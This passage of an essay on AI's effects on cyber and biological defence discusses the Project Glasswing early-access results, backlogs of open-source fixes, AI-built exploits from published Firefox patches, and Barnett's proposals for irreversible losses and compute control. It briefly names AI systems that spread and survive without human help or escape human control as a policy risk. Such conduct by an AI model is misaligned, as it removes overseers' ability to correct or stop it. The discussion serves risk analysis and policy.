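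*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), the most careful study of what happened, compares 13 large American organisations that had early access, such as Microsoft, Google and Cisco, with 267 Chinese companies that Anthropic's rules excluded. Relative to the Chinese companies, the organisations with access publicly disclosed about 120% more flaws, or about 36 more per organisation each month. Disclosures of serious flaws rose at least as fast as those of minor ones.

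The comparison is imperfect because Chinese companies are smaller on average and follow different disclosure rules. When Mosk used 26 large companies from outside China instead, the increase was only about 40% and statistically less certain. That second comparison also had to stop in May.

The extra discoveries didn't seem to slow repairs. For flaws reported by one outside programme, the evidence rules out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Attackers didn't clearly benefit from the extra disclosures either. The share of disclosed flaws they exploited within a month fell by about two-thirds relative to the Chinese companies, although Mosk calls this decline "suggestive rather than established".

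But the number of exploited flaws stayed at about 6.5 a month for the whole group, so the share fell mainly because the companies disclosed many more flaws that nobody was attacking. The data can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall. Early access may still prevent attacks later, because hackers probably developed many of their 2026 attacks before the project began.

### The repair queue

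The results look much worse for open-source software, which anyone can use and modify and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic's progress report *Project Glasswing* (May 2026) acknowledged that people could no longer check and repair flaws as fast as AI found them. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

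The queue has since grown. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), written for the security company VulnCheck, counts the fixes recorded in Anthropic's public figures in September. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports an updated count from November.

| | September count | November count |
|---|---|---|
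| Possible flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Listed in Anthropic's public ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Recorded as fixed | 202 | 217 |

In about two months, the number of possible flaws rose by 45% and the number of recorded fixes by 7%. Maintainers had fixed 0.6% of everything the AI reported, but this understates the project's progress because many of the findings may be wrong. By October, Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000. After removing duplicates and withdrawn reports, Garrity found that about 4% of the listed findings had been fixed. Anthropic also says it probably misses some repairs that maintainers don't announce.

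Mistaken reports use up maintainers' time too. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, received 45 reports through the project. Of the 34 he had examined by early November, 19 didn't describe security flaws, and he had confirmed six as low severity.

These figures are compatible with Mosk's, because large companies pay people to fix their own code, while a volunteer may have to deal with many reports in the evenings. In the first three weeks of a separate Anthropic security service, business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own code. Mosk's measure of repair speed also covers only flaws that companies have already fixed and disclosed.

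A published fix can also help attackers before users receive it. In the browser tests by Ament and colleagues, GLM-5.3 analyzed repairs that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users. It identified the flaws and built successful attacks on six consecutive releases, each in under two days. Similar attempts against Google's Chrome failed. Mozilla already updates Firefox every week, but hospitals and factories often install updates much more slowly. Mosk's data don't show when users installed updates.

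The first patch may not be enough either. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) describes tests in which an AI defender changed a program's code and an AI attacker tried again. The attacker won 115 of 117 rounds. In one case the patch stopped the original attack, but the attacker read the patch and found a way around it. The rounds weren't independent, because they were part of longer contests in which the attacker could learn as it went. The results still suggest that counting patches exaggerates how much safer software has become.

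By late October, a series of critical vulnerability disclosures had become known as "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, treats it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise, but sees security teams' heavy workload as a sign that the system is working. Both could be true, since defenders can repair newly discovered flaws but attackers can also target them.

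Restricting early access also left some defenders out. Many people outside China use Chinese routers and cameras, whose makers couldn't use Mythos Preview. Independent researchers partly made up for this. Mosk found that researchers who had previously worked only on the software of companies in the project reported 57% fewer flaws in that software, and about two and a half times as many in the software of other companies outside China.

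A head start of a few months seems long enough for a well-staffed company to find and repair many flaws in products that update themselves, but it is too short for most organisations that depend on volunteers or old equipment. Paying maintainers to check reports and write fixes would probably make the next delay more useful.

### Why biology may need longer

A software company can send a repair to millions of computers in a day, but a vaccine has to be tested in trials, manufactured and given to each person. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and the first vaccines to complete large trials won approval in Western countries that December. That was extraordinarily fast for a vaccine, but it took more than twice as long as the head start in Project Glasswing.

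A better model might shorten the design stage much more than the other stages. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, recommend that governments identify early any abilities that greatly favour attackers and be ready to delay their spread, if necessary by controlling access to compute. Biotechnology may be one area where AI greatly favours attackers, though nobody has tested this with a biological equivalent of Project Glasswing.

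Some biological defences work against many diseases, so governments can build them before a particular threat appears. Toner suggests stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring, screening DNA orders and preparing factories that can quickly switch to a new vaccine. Most of these would also be useful in a natural pandemic. But they take years to build, so a government that starts when a dangerous model appears will probably be too late.

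Biological attackers are also slower, because they still need materials and laboratory skill, whereas a hacker can use a working attack at once. This gives defenders extra time, but nobody knows how much. Since defence against biological attacks is slow and a single epidemic could kill millions of people, the case for withholding weights is stronger for a model with dangerous biological skills than for one that is only good at hacking.

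### Losses that governments can't reverse

Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants supply control to give governments time to build defences and to preserve their option of stopping AI development altogether if they later decide it is too dangerous. To keep that option, governments would ban training above a set amount of compute, move large clusters into monitored data centres and check that rival countries were doing the same.

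Barnett lists 15 developments that could make such a ban harder or impossible, and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | More efficient algorithms; new kinds of AI, or models that gain dangerous abilities by running for longer; development of a catastrophically dangerous model; release of such a model; release of an AI that can spread and survive without human help |
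| Difficult to reverse | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of chip production; training on scattered chips; failure of limits on research; society's dependence on AI; a more divided world or a war between major powers |
| Reversible | Tampering with chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal to accept inspections; weak enforcement |

The worst losses mostly involve information, because people can't unlearn a published method, and no government can prove that it has deleted every copy of a model. Barnett is less definite about hardware, rating the loss of track of chips as difficult to reverse in the table but writing in the text that their widespread proliferation "might be effectively irreversible". But chips age and fail, so a government that stopped new ones from spreading would gradually regain some control.

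Barnett argues that governments should act early because nobody can tell in advance when they will pass the point of no return. Barnett recommends that they find existing stockpiles of chips, require location checks on new ones, and keep chipmaking machines out of countries that are unlikely to accept inspections. Barnett also recommends encouraging small customers to rent computing power rather than buy chips, which would keep the hardware in fewer places.

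Governments would limit research later, if they decided to stop AI development. Without such limits, Barnett expects better algorithms to undermine a ban within months. Officials might track the fairly small number of leading researchers and interview them about their work. This would become much less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves.

Keeping an option open makes most sense when it places little burden on people, and some of these measures would be useful anyway. Better records of large chip clusters, for example, would also help to catch smugglers. Research limits are much harder to justify. They fit Kapoor and Narayanan's description of an extraordinary intervention, since they would restrict scientists because of what others might do with their discoveries. Barnett's idea of a catastrophically dangerous model is also very broad, as it includes models that cause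 no harm themselves but could be modified to help build a dangerous one. An authoritarian government could also turn the power to monitor researchers and data centres against its critics.

Toner and Barnett disagree partly because they worry about different dangers. Toner limits her argument to misuse, because societies have long experience of adapting to criminals with new tools. She is much less confident that adaptation would work against an AI that escapes human control, which is one of the dangers Barnett most wants to prevent. She even thinks that tracking features in chips might help the United States and China check each other's compliance with an agreement on advanced AI. Such an agreement would mainly concern clusters of many thousands of chips, so it could exempt gaming cards.
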